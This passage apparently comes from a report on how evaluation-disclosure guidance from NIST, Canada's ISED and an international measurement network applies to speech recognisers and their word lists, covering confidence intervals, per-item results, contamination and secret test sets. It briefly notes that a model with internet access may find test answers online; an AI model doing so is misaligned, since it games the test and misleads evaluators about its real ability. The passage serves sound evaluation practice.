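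*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond the scope of the test. The draft also warns that a model with internet access may find the answers online. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as the totals. For a recogniser, that would mean publishing the number of errors in every utterance with every lexicon. Other researchers could then calculate paired intervals or remove utterances they later find in the training text.

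The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its July 2026 guide on NIST's draft. The guide advises evaluators who adjust a test over several runs to record what they changed each time, why, and how the result changed. Under this advice, a developer who tries five lexicons on the test set and keeps the best would report all five. The guide also recommends considering the risk of contamination when choosing a test, but it does not cover how to interpret results.

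*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives a shorter set of minimum disclosures that includes the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflict of interest. It also recommends keeping part of a test set secret, so that evaluators can compare scores on the public and secret parts. This applies to lexicons too, because publishing a test's transcripts also reveals its word list.

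None of this guidance was written for recognisers, and its categories can leave out a lexicon. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft that may become the basis of an international standard, provides templates for datasets and for models. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, excluding other system components, and an AI dataset as data for training or evaluation. A word list that only guides the search fits neither definition, so a developer could complete both templates without mentioning it.

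NIST has also begun to test models on data that their developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text. Developers can't copy words into a lexicon from transcripts they have never seen, so readers can rely less on what the developers disclose. The organisers would still have to say whether they supplied a word list and how they made it.
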